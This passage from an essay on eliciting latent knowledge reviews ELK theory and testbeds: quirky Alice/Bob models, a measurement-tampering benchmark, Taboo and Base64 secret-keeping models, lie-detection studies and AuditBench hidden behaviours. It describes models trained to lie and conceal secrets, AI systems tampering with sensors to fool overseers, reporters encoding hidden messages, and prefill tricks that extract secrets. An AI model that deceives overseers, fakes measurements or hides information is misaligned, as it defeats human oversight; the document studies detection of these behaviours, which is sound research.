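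A commenter on the post was pessimistic about this and much more pessimistic about "neuralese", the activation vectors that one neural network might pass to another. An English speaker can rely on shared Latin roots and a sense of how grammar works. People would have no such intuitions about neuralese and would find it harder to write down rules or think of consistency checks.

Christiano replied that he was comparably optimistic about the two cases. He saw other difficulties with neuralese, and didn't imagine the approach working there unless the networks happened to be "introspective". But he didn't think honesty would generalise worse just because the language was stranger. Earlier in the discussion he had said that honest translation is the same task every time, which makes it more plausible that a model could learn it from some examples and apply it to others.

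The commenter seems right that strangeness makes checking harder, because people build their checks from concepts they have. Neither side had experimental results showing whether it also makes honesty harder to learn.

Some methods do seem to depend on the relation between the two sets of concepts. *Implications of automated ontology identification* is a forum post on learning human concepts from a limited set of answers. In its discussion, one participant points out that a strong preference for simple reporters could exclude the direct translator, because it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor. The seven probing methods that Mallen and colleagues tested are all linear, meaning that each probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. Such a probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

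Anomaly detection looks more promising, because it doesn't require anyone to translate the model's state. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer while the model answered easy questions truthfully. They then measured how much the outputs on harder questions differed from that pattern. With the best probes, a random case from the untruthful contexts looked more unusual than a random truthful one 95% of the time.

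Even this method isn't wholly independent of human concepts, since the best probes learned from human-readable labels. It also only warns that something is unusual, and if a powerful AI proposes a plan that nobody can follow, its internal state might look unusual whether or not the plan is safe.

The fourth premise is therefore best investigated separately for each method. Experimenters could keep the questions fixed, train models that represent the answers in increasingly strange ways, and see whether the method's score falls. A steady score wouldn't guarantee that the method would work on a much stranger model, but it would be better evidence than a single success with a familiar one.

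### Which humans lack the knowledge

The argument also uses "human" in two senses. Planted knowledge is human knowledge because somebody can state it. But the human who matters in training is the overseer, who may not be able to state it.

Friedl and colleagues make a related point by taking "latent" to mean hidden from whoever is asking the question. They illustrate this with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that the planet should exist, but it remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. It was then briefly observable to him while still latent for everyone else.

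Experimenters can create this situation on purpose. Mallen and colleagues describe sandwiching, in which experts who know more than the model score the results. The method for extracting knowledge can rely only on people who know less than the model, either because they aren't experts or because the researchers have deliberately limited what they can do. The overseer then lacks the knowledge, but an answer key still exists.

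Only the overseer's ignorance matters for the reporter's training, because a human simulator learns to predict the overseer's labels. An expert who knows better but doesn't provide the labels has no effect on its score. An overseer who doesn't know French can therefore be a fair stand-in for one who doesn't understand the SmartVault's plans.

But it also matters what people other than the overseers know, because the model may have learned from their writing. A model that answers questions about French has probably read French speakers explaining the language in English, so it may have learned both the right answer and the words for giving it. If nobody had ever had the relevant concepts, the model would have to find those words itself. A test that uses a newly generated program reproduces this difficulty, while one that relies only on the overseers' ignorance does not.

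Part of the original argument still holds. If nobody can state a fact, nobody can put it in an answer key in a form people understand. A machine could list it under a number, but a correct answer would mean nothing to the person who received it. For the same reason, no owner could ask about it.

The argument fails for facts that people can state but a model represents in an unfamiliar way. Experimenters can ask about such a fact, record the answer and score a reporter on it. It is harder to show that the representation is unfamiliar, since a reporter could also score well if the model used ordinary human concepts.

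## What existing testbeds plant in their models

Experimenters have planted secret words and errors tied to the name "Bob" in models, and have given them instructions in code and tasks from which they have to work out a fact. In nearly all of these testbeds, an English speaker could state the planted knowledge in a sentence.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues released their "quirky" language models in December 2023. They assembled 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each set separately, producing 96 models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a mistaken rule when "Bob" appears. In the hemisphere questions, for example, Bob's rule is that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. In another set, his rule is that the largest city in a region is its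 capital.

These rules often give the right answer, so a probe can't find the truth just by reversing Bob's answers. The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and then used them on prompts with Bob's. Under Alice's name, the labels match both the truth and the model's upcoming output. The truth and the output differ only under Bob's name, so a probe could learn to track either one, much as a reporter could be a direct translator or a human simulator.

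To measure which it had learned, they calculated the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A share of 0% means the probe did no better than the floor, which is the AUC of a probe that learned Bob's answers under Bob's name. A share of 100% means it matched the ceiling, which is the AUC of a probe that learned the correct answers under Alice's name.

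When only the name changed, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. It adds each of the two possible answers to the question, records the model's activations for both versions, and fits a logistic regression to them.

In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The published share of the gap recovered is 75% (the rounded figures give 76%). That is an average, and the same method recovered 92% on the hemisphere questions but only 49% on subtraction.

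Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output. A practitioner would have to choose a layer without seeing the answers to the hard questions, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of questions it had trained on.

None of this knowledge is foreign to humans. "Hard" examples had, for instance, larger numbers or smaller cities. Mallen and colleagues warn against using their results as a guide to what people find difficult. They also admit that their models mostly can't produce output that humans would struggle to evaluate. Since they need a ground truth to score against, they test on questions they can already answer and hope the methods will carry over to more capable systems.

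### A diamond in a Python list

Four months earlier, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues had built a version of the SmartVault that a computer can check (*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, 2023). The vault is a list in the programming language Python that starts with a diamond in it. Short pieces of code act as a protector and a robber. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness of anything in it, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

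In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and replaces the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber's code then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out as if it were there.

The researchers took a small model pretrained on a large amount of code and trained it to predict the measurements. They gave it no labels for the diamond, but they could find out where the diamond was by running the program. This is the closest testbed in this section to the original thought experiment, because working out what happened to the diamond, without being told, would help the model predict the measurements.

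The design also limits what the overseer knows. The training data includes 5,000 trusted examples, built from 29 kinds of action that never lead to successful tampering, so the measurements always match the truth. Another 20,000 examples use those kinds of action plus 76 more complicated ones. In 40% of these 20,000, the measurements all look good and the diamond is safe, while in 10% they all look good but the diamond is gone. A detection method can use the measurements from every example, but it gets no true labels for the 20,000. Its score is the chance that it ranks a genuine success above a faked one.

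Three more datasets have the same structure. In one, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that has to earn a sum of money by a deadline, and in some of them the AI plans to fool an auditor instead. In another, the task is to decide whether a text meets some condition, and the measurements are signs left by a rewriting step that other conditions can also trigger. In the last, the task is to decide whether a program is correct, given its test results. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

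One of the better methods looks for failed tampering, which has probably occurred if one measurement indicates that the diamond is gone and the others indicate that it is there. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases and then applied it to examples where all the measurements agreed.

On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well these methods did, writing in one place that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that all four did. On the stories, the failed-tampering probe did best but was far from perfect, and some probes trained on the trusted stories ranked faked successes above real ones more often than not. On the programs, no method clearly beat the baselines. The model was also much worse at predicting individual test results (an AUC of 0.77, against 0.97 for the diamond measurements),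 so it may not have contained enough knowledge for any method to extract.

Mallen and colleagues consider this testbed less relevant than their own to overseeing capable models, because its builders didn't train the true answers into the model. That is also its main advantage for studying concepts, since the model had to learn a prediction task and find its own way to represent the vault. How much that representation differs from a programmer's is unknown, and the difference may be small because the model was trained on a lot of human code.

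Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering should be easier than extracting arbitrary knowledge from a model, which they don't claim to be able to do in general. They reason that failed attempts at tampering leave evidence, and that faked measurements agree for a different reason than real ones do. An overseer could in principle use either clue without understanding the AI's plan, which is encouraging for cases where the model's concepts are strange. But an AI skilled enough at tampering might leave no failed attempts to learn from. The researchers also wrote the tampering into their data by hand, and didn't train any model to evade their detectors.

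### A word that nobody tells the model

Experimenters can plant a fact in a model without stating it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 models to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each model gives hints about its own secret word but never says it. A more capable model wrote the training conversations, in which the word never appears and the player never guesses it, so the trained model has to infer the word from the hints alone. In a later version of the testbed, the hints for "gold" mention wedding rings, Olympic victory and a metal that doesn't tarnish.

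This shows that a planted fact need not reach the model in the experimenters' own words. But the secret is still an ordinary English word. The researchers drew all 20 secret words from a list of 1,000 common nouns, and chose only words that the model reads and writes as a single token, its basic unit of text. Each word had presumably appeared many times in the model's training data before anyone made it a secret.

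Each method had ten attempts per model and counted as successful if at least one was right. Asking directly for the word never worked, but more devious prompts worked for 17.5% of the models. Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" worked for 15% at the beginning of a game and 70% after three turns of play. The most effective method was to show the hints to another language model, which guessed the word in 95% of cases.

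The researchers also looked for the word inside the models, using two methods. The *logit lens* converts the activations at an intermediate layer into predictions of the next word, as if that layer were the last. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often say what a feature stands for. With one candidate per attempt, each method found the word for 35% of the models. With five, the logit lens found it for 75% and the autoencoder for 55%.

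Cywiński and colleagues put little weight on the 95% figure because they doubt that reading hints would work on a model hiding an objective. They call a one-word secret a relatively simple kind of hidden knowledge and suggest that others try abstract concepts.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025) added two more kinds of secret. Each model in one family treats every user as a woman, or every user as a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. If someone asks how much iron they need each day, the "female" model gives the recommendation for women. Another model receives an extra instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish or in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal it.

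A smaller language model acts as the auditor. It receives one exchange, sometimes with the output of an extraction method, and guesses the secret. The table gives its success rates, in per cent, for exchanges in which the user asked for the secret directly. For the coded instruction, the figure is GPT-4's rating of how close the best of five guesses came to the original.

| What the auditor had to go on | Taboo word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
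|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Words from the logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| A reply that the auditor had started for the model | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| A user's message that the model had completed | 7 | 97 | 98 |

For two of the three secrets, the best methods didn't need access to the model's internals. The models had learned not to reveal the secret when replying as the assistant, but they did reveal it when writing the user's side of the conversation.

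The Taboo word was harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed the English word. The success rate rose notably when the researchers asked for the word in another language. The model seems to have learned not to say "gold" but kept the concept, which it could still express in other ways.

The logit lens did much better when the user asked only for a hint, raising the auditor's success on the Taboo word from 42% to 84%. When the user demands the word, the model can refuse without representing it, so the word may not be in the activations. Any method that reads a model's internal state can recover only what the model is representing at that moment.

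The study also suggests that the way knowledge is planted can make it too easy to find. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models only on the secret conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and the methods that read those activations looked unrealistically good on Taboo. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a secret learned over a long and varied training might be more spread out and harder to find.

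### Testing without the relevant labels

Most of these researchers mention models that know more than people. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, set their rules with that possibility in mind. They reason that if a model had superhuman knowledge, nobody could correctly label what it says. So they don't let a method learn from labelled examples of the lies it will have to detect, or from anything else that requires understanding the test. They do allow it to learn from unrelated material, such as ordinary true and false statements.

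The researchers tested methods in five settings, using Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. In two of the settings, they planted nothing. They found that the public version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 would choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if the user seemed to want the right one in order to hurt somebody, and would make false statements when its assigned role put it under pressure to do so.

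They fine-tuned the models in the other three settings. One model solves maths problems well only if the prompt contains a password. Another follows a coded instruction and denies having received it. The last has a hidden tendency to do whatever it believes will score highly with reward models, which are the systems that score a model's answers during training.

The coded instruction shows how existing testbeds imitate a gap in knowledge. Wang and colleagues encrypted the instruction so that the model would know something its overseers didn't. The code moves every letter 19 places along the alphabet, so that "treat" becomes "mkxtm". This works for the experiment because an overseer who can't read the code can't tell whether the model is lying about it. But anyone could crack the code by trying all 25 shifts and would find a plain English phrase, so the gap exists only for an overseer who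 hasn't decoded it.

In the reward-model setting, researchers made up 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They trained the model on documents describing these biases before the training that gave it its hidden tendency. Pretraining leakage can't explain how the model knows about the biases, because nobody had written about them before. But the biases involve concepts people already have, such as chocolate, recipes and liking.

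Before any intervention, the models gave honest responses 27% of the time on average. Further training on examples of a model admitting to deceptive instructions or earlier lies raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65%. To detect lies, the researchers mostly asked the model whether a transcript contained false statements, which gave an average AUC of 0.82. Asking the same question after honesty training worked best, with an AUC of 0.88.

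Probes for truth did badly in the later study's early trials, and the researchers gave up on them. Probes recovered most of the gap in the quirky models, but Mallen and colleagues trained each probe on labeled, easier questions from the same set, which the later study's rules forbid. The two studies also used different models and kinds of falsehood, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the labels.

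It isn't always clear that the model knew the answer. Without the password, the maths model might believe its wrong solutions, or it might be confused. Wang and colleagues checked by having it write the user's next message after a solution. The message conceded an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. They think the model generally recognises its mistakes, but call the evidence significant rather than definitive. The answer key contains the correct solution, but researchers have to establish by other means that the model had it too.

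### What depends on the planting

Having only a few models is another weakness in a testbed. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of research papers, argues that this makes it impossible to know whether a successful tool works in general or just exploits how someone built one particular model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) responded to this problem by building 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. The behaviours include excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties. The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour, in different ways. They also built an AI agent that investigates a model with whatever tools they let it use.

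Sheshadri and colleagues found behaviours easier to uncover when a model had learned them from synthetic documents than when it had learned them from demonstrations. An extraction method's score therefore depends partly on how the experimenters planted the knowledge, even when the knowledge itself is the same. The agent they used to look for these behaviours did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its replies.

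The quirky models show signs of this too. Mallen and colleagues mostly used a form of fine-tuning that makes only small changes to a model's weights. When they allowed all the weights to change, the best method's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69%, excluding the largest model. The drop is fairly small, but it suggests that light training may leave the truth easier to find.

### Hiding an answer doesn't erase it

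These experiments are good evidence about concealment. Models that learned to output falsehoods mostly kept track of the truth and did not defend the falsehoods wherever they came up. The quirky models still represented the right answer under Bob's name, and a probe with access to the correct labels there could recover 98% of the gap. The gender models stopped hiding the secret when writing as the user. Wang and colleagues found that even models trained to lie could often classify their own lies as false in a separate conversation.

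The evidence comes from models deliberately trained to conceal things, usually with a short round of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues take their result as some evidence that lies that hold up across many contexts don't easily arise by default, though they say they made little effort to produce a model that lies coherently. A model that learned to lie consistently over a long training run might well be harder to catch.

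A human simulator also doesn't need to conceal anything in this sense, since it answers correctly wherever people can check. Mallen and colleagues raise a similar possibility: a model might always use a process that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only where nobody can supervise it. Their own models answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name Alice, and the probes learn from those cases. Mallen and colleagues leave models without a truthful mode to future work.

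### From easy questions to hard ones

The results on generalisation are encouraging but narrower. A probe trained on easy sums can often correctly classify harder sums as true or false, even when the model answers them wrongly. This was far from obvious beforehand, because the difficulty and the model's behaviour both changed at once.

But the easy and hard questions in each set were of the same kind. Adding two four-digit numbers takes more steps than adding two small ones, but no new concept. A probe that carries over from the easy questions to the hard ones has been shown to generalize to harder problems of the same kind, and perhaps to track how the model stores true and false. It hasn't been tested on a model that switches to different concepts when the problem gets harder, which an overseer of a very capable system might face. Roger's trusted and untrusted examples differ more, and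 the results there were much more mixed.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), researchers at Anthropic test easy-to-hard methods on new datasets designed to include difficulties that the methods would probably meet in practice.

### Methods that need a word for the answer

All of these models were pretrained on human writing. In the October study of secrets, the researchers applied the same internal methods to the original, untuned model, and the auditor did no better than with the exchange alone, except that the base model could already decode some Base64. This indicates that fine-tuning taught the models new secrets, which they could express in vocabulary they already had.

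Several of the extraction methods depend on existing vocabulary. The logit lens can return only tokens, and it did well on Taboo partly because every secret was a single token. Autoencoder features are more flexible, but the auditor received them as English descriptions or similar words. If a model used a concept with no name, these tools might return loosely related words, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise.

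Probes don't have this problem, since they need only labels. A probe could in principle learn to read "the diamond is gone" from a representation that no word describes. It isn't known whether one would, and these testbeds can't show it, because their models could nearly always represent the answer in terms learned from people.

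## Why missing concepts make honest reporting harder to train

The labels people can supply fit a direct translator and a human simulator equally well, so something other than the labels has to decide which one training finds. One candidate is simplicity. Developers often add a penalty for complexity to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = answering loss + λ × complexity

Here λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. If two reporters have the same answering loss, the simpler one has the lower total for any λ. Christiano and colleagues mention two common techniques that might favor simpler reporters in this way. Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, and early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every detail.

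A direct translator initially seems simpler than a human simulator, which would favor honest reporting. The simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the world, a way of drawing conclusions from that model, and a way of reading the predicted video. The translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's internal state. If developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are, the translator needs just a few definitions. The simulator still needs the whole human model, because people use many kinds of background knowledge to interpret a video.

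But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human's model, so it stays the same however large or strange the predictor becomes, while the translator's can keep growing. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that has to report how many people are in a room. It might need only a short definition of a person if the predictor works with rigid bodies, a longer one for molecules, and longer ones still for atoms and fields. They admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the growth couldn't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

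### Where the simpler reporter changes

For illustration, suppose complexity is the number of parameters, and a human simulator needs 10 million. Suppose also that the translator has to define 100 human concepts and uses 10 parameters for each predictor variable that a concept depends on. If every concept depends on n variables, the translator needs 100 × 10 × n = 1,000n parameters.

| Predictor variables per human concept (n) | Direct translator | Human simulator | Which one the penalty favors |
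|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | Translator |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | Translator |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Simulator |

The penalty favors the honest reporter when n is below 10,000 and the dishonest one when n is above it, even though the labels are equally good in every row. Real training doesn't count parameters this neatly, and gradient descent may not find the simplest reporter, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

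A linear probe on planted knowledge belongs at the easy end of this table. It needs one weight per activation and one constant, or 4,097 parameters, to read one yes/no answer from 4,096 activations. Similar probes recovered most of the truth from the quirky models, so translation evidently took few parameters there. That is weak evidence about the bottom row, where the translator is hundreds of thousands of times larger than such a probe.

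The simulator may also need fewer parameters than the table suggests. A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it well already has a model of people, which the reporter could reuse. If reuse cut the simulator to 10,000 parameters, the crossover would fall to n = 10. Christiano and colleagues think some reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. They concentrate on simulators that model people from scratch because a method that only prevents reuse would not affect those.

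Christiano later qualified the claim that direct translation can become arbitrarily complex, saying in an online exchange about the report that he meant complex in absolute terms. A translator might always be 0.1% as complex as the predictor, for example, and so grow without limit as the predictor grows. He reasoned that, by ARC's test, a predictor knows a fact only if it uses the fact to predict better. So there is some hope that the translator needs no more complexity than the part of the predictor that uses such facts, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model.

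If he is right, training an honest reporter alongside a predictor might take only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. But a complexity penalty could still pick the wrong reporter, because it compares the translator with the simulator, not with the predictor. The translator in the bottom row has a billion parameters, which is 0.1% of a trillion-parameter predictor but a hundred times the size of the simulator. The 2021 report also gives less reason for hope, since it counted cases where the translation is more complex than the predictor itself among the hardest.

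### Penalties on time and abrupt changes

Developers could penalise computing time instead of complexity. A simulator has to work through a lot of human reasoning to answer a single question, while a translator may be able to look up what the predictor has already computed. The translator's advantage might grow as predictors get larger.

The translator's speed advantage over the simulator disappears if the training questions require only easy human reasoning. The simulator's time is then roughly fixed, and a translator that must read many of a predictor's 10 trillion variables could be slower. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than their others, because a cleverly chosen set of hard questions might restore the advantage.

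Developers could apply a related penalty to reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's computation, because a simulator's answer depends on what the whole video will show. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the thief has gone. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but the simulator also needs the predictor's later result about whether people will see the rip.

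In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided, so the simulator can answer sooner than the translator.

Another idea from the Alignment Research Center's prize contest is to penalize abrupt changes in the answers. *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a thief who makes a series of attempts, putting up the fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing in the room differs between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a translator gives nearly the same answers. A simulator reports a theft on the ninth attempt and a safe diamond on the tenth, so the penalty should favor the translator.

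To apply this penalty, developers must be able to tell when the world has changed only a little. They could look for small changes in the predictor's state, but this works only if the predictor represents similar situations in similar ways. If it stores its beliefs as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly, even though the new sentence describes a very different world. Honest answers would then change abruptly too. So this method also depends on how the predictor represents things, even though developers can use the method without understanding the representation.

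### Better labels

Developers could instead try to make training favor honest reporting by using labels that a human simulator would get wrong. The 2021 report considers three ways to do this, each meant to fix a problem with the one before.

In the simplest, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

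But other people could still understand the operator's trick. A reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It only has to match the predictor, not reason perfectly, which would be impossible because it would include breaking good encryption. If the predictor correctly forecasts what the hacked camera will show, it must have found the weakness, and a capable reporter working in human concepts could find it too. If the predictor misses the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer, so no training example favors the translator in either case.

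The two reporters give different answers later, when a much stronger AI runs the vault. That AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that depends on physics nobody knows. The thorough observer would then check everything a person could think of, find nothing wrong, and report that the diamond is safe.

In the next strategy, people try to learn the missing physics with AI assistants that help them do science much faster, until an operator understands attacks like this one well enough to carry them out and label them. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as well as possible, although nobody knows how to guarantee that.

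Their objection concerns the amount of computation required. They want a method that needs only slightly more than training the predictor alone, because developers might otherwise choose an unsafe system that needs less. Gradient descent may learn some things with far less computation than it would take to help people understand them. They compare this to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take much less computation than training a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In that case, people would still understand less than the predictor when the computation budget ran out, and a reporter could simulate people with the best understanding the budget allowed.

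This counterexample depends on a guess about how science compares with gradient descent. The paper says someone might be able to undermine it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. AlphaFold makes the guess plausible, but its inability to explain its predictions doesn't show that an explanation would take a lot of work to find.

If gradient descent works better than human learning, people could use it to improve their own model of the world. *Imitative generalization* does this by searching over many possible changes to that model. A trained system estimates how well a person, with AI help, would predict the video after adopting each change. The search selects for the change that gives the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. Someone then adopts the new model, operates the vault and labels the results.

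Ideally, the new model would include a better theory of transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In a worse case, the best model for predicting video has no concept of a diamond or a robber. A person could use it to predict every frame and still not know how to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" A model that kept the word "diamond" but changed its meaning without anyone noticing might be even worse.

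This is an ontology mismatch, and better predictions don't help with it. A person can adopt the predictor's model and still not know how it relates to what they care about.

### Simulating whoever wrote the answer key

The people who score a testbed have concepts and limits too. Suppose experimenters write an answer key for 1,000 vaults, and a reporter matches every answer. It may be translating the predictor's knowledge, or it may be answering as the experimenters would. Both kinds of reporter get every question right as long as the key is correct, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

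A reporter could learn to simulate the expert who wrote a testbed's answer key without ever seeing the key. Some contest entrants proposed training on the judgments of increasingly careful people, in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might just learn to simulate someone more careful than anyone in the training data. If simulating that person is simpler and faster than translating what the model knows, nothing in training favors a reporter that translates. In a testbed, that person could be the expert who wrote the key, especially if the model has read a lot of what such experts write.

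Experimenters can reply that some answer keys don't depend on anyone's judgment. In the Python SmartVault, the program records where the diamond is, so a reporter that simulates the overseer will be wrong whenever the robber successfully fakes the measurements. On this view, a reporter that scores well must be using the predictor's knowledge.

This is true if the only alternative is a reporter that simulates the overseer. But the thorough observer from the operator strategy could also do well. That reporter uses human concepts to make its best guess from the predicted observations, and it needs nothing else from the predictor. A similar approach worked on the Taboo models, whose secret words another language model could usually guess from the hints.

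A key can separate a direct translator from a thorough simulator only if it includes facts that the predictor knows and that the best human-style reasoning would miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simulator of an ordinary observer would get 700 of the 1,000 vaults right, a simulator of a thorough observer 980, and a direct translator all of them. The first simulator would be easy to identify from its score of 70%. The other two reporters differ on only 20 vaults, and that difference would be easy to miss if the translator also made a few mistakes. If the experimenters didn't think to include those 20 vaults, the two would score the same.

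Experimenters could also choose facts that no one could work out, such as the contents of an encrypted message that an equally clever observer would need an impractically long time to decrypt. But the predictor may not be able to decrypt it either, in which case both reporters fail.

The experimenters could avoid this problem by training the predictor on the original message. A reporter could then recover the message only from the predictor, so the experimenters' reply is completely right in this case. But the predictor would be storing an ordinary human sentence, and translating it could be as easy as in the cases at the top of the table. It is much harder to build a test where the predictor both knows something no observer could infer and represents it in concepts that people lack.

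### A reporter that rolls dice

If scores aren't enough, experimenters could check whether a reporter's answers depend on what is actually happening. A human simulator gives the same answer for any two vaults that produce identical videos, even if only one still holds the diamond. Several contest entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or change more when the predictor's state changes.

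The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that works out what a person would consider possible after watching the video, then picks one of those possibilities, each with about the probability the person would give it. It uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary value that determines which possibility it picks.

Suppose people who watch a video would be 90% confident that the diamond is safe, and thieves have taken the diamond from 10 of the 100 vaults that produce that video. The random-seed reporter reports about 10 thefts, but on average only one of them is real. It is right about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a reporter that always outputs "safe" is right 90% of the time. The random-seed reporter's answers are less accurate because they depend heavily on the predictor's state.

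If an experimenter alters a predictor's activations and the reporter's answer changes, this shows that the reporter uses the activations, but not that it decodes them correctly. An answer key would reveal this reporter's failure if the test included vaults that look the same on video.

A more demanding proposal, which did win prizes, rewards a reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. A limited AI would struggle to use random answers. But a reporter could send useful information in code. If people don't know what is happening on the dark side of the moon, for example, the reporter could make up answers about it that encode other information for the second AI.

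Developers could leave out questions about the moon. Leaving out every question that people can't answer from the video would be harder, because those include whether anyone tampered with the camera.

### Answers that don't fit together

Another approach is to compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a thief will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Usually there is a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance that it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Repeatedly accessing the same place in the computer's memory looks harmless but is a step towards tampering. The predictor has learned this, so it raises the chance of tampering to 49% after that action. A person who sees the same action still thinks the chance is 1%.

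The diamond will therefore look safe about 50% of the time after this action, whereas a person would have expected 2%. A direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stopped the thief. A human simulator also puts the chance that the diamond will look safe at about 50%, but it has no basis for favoring either explanation, so it assigns each a 25% chance.

The simulator also treats the two explanations as almost mutually exclusive, because either one is enough to account for the video. It assigns only a 0.5% chance to both being true, whereas two independent events with these probabilities would occur together about 6% of the time. People could notice this odd pattern without understanding what the memory access does.

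This check is appealing because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers in the hard cases. But a reporter could learn to adjust its answers to remove the pattern the check looks for, and this might take less computation than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this possibility "very far from watertight". They can't rule out that some consistency check would make honesty the easier option, but nobody has shown that any particular check always does.

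### Worst cases and real models

Christiano and colleagues write that many machine learning researchers are sceptical of theoretical work like theirs because it lacks good feedback and is only loosely connected to real risks. They share many of these concerns themselves.

They describe two optimistic views. The first is that a reporter trained on questions people can answer will also answer the harder ones honestly, and strange concepts will never cause much trouble. The second is that trouble will come only with superintelligent systems, and developers can first use weaker systems, whose work people can check in pieces, to help solve the problem.

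The Alignment Research Center also discusses a common argument for optimism, which is that a system that is honest early in training should stay honest, because small updates can preserve honesty and losing it would take a larger one. Based on this argument, several entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. The first reporter could then be a translator, learned while translation is easy, and later translators would never have to be compared with a simulator from scratch. In the crossover example, this could keep a reporter honest well past n = 10,000.

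But a predictor might acquire an entirely new way of predicting. The new method could have very little influence at first, but an honest reporter would immediately need a complete translator for it. If that translator needed a billion parameters and a simulator needed 10 million, the penalty would favor using the simulator for the new method. The reporter might then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

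How often this happens is an empirical question. The optimists' view seems reasonable if models change their concepts gradually, but the worst-case argument is stronger if they acquire new concepts all at once.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect the messiness of real networks to help much. They would find it odd for a method to work on a complicated real predictor but fail on a simple imaginary one whose honest reporter they can describe. But messiness might delay the problem. They give a caricature in which a method that works on a tidy model with up to a billion parameters might work on a messy one with up to a trillion, because most of the messy model's parameters wouldn't belong to a single picture of the world.

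A delay like that could matter a great deal to a developer, who needs a method for a particular model, not necessarily one that works forever. But the delay is less reassuring if nobody can tell when it is about to end. Christiano and colleagues argue that theory can help with this by identifying what to measure.

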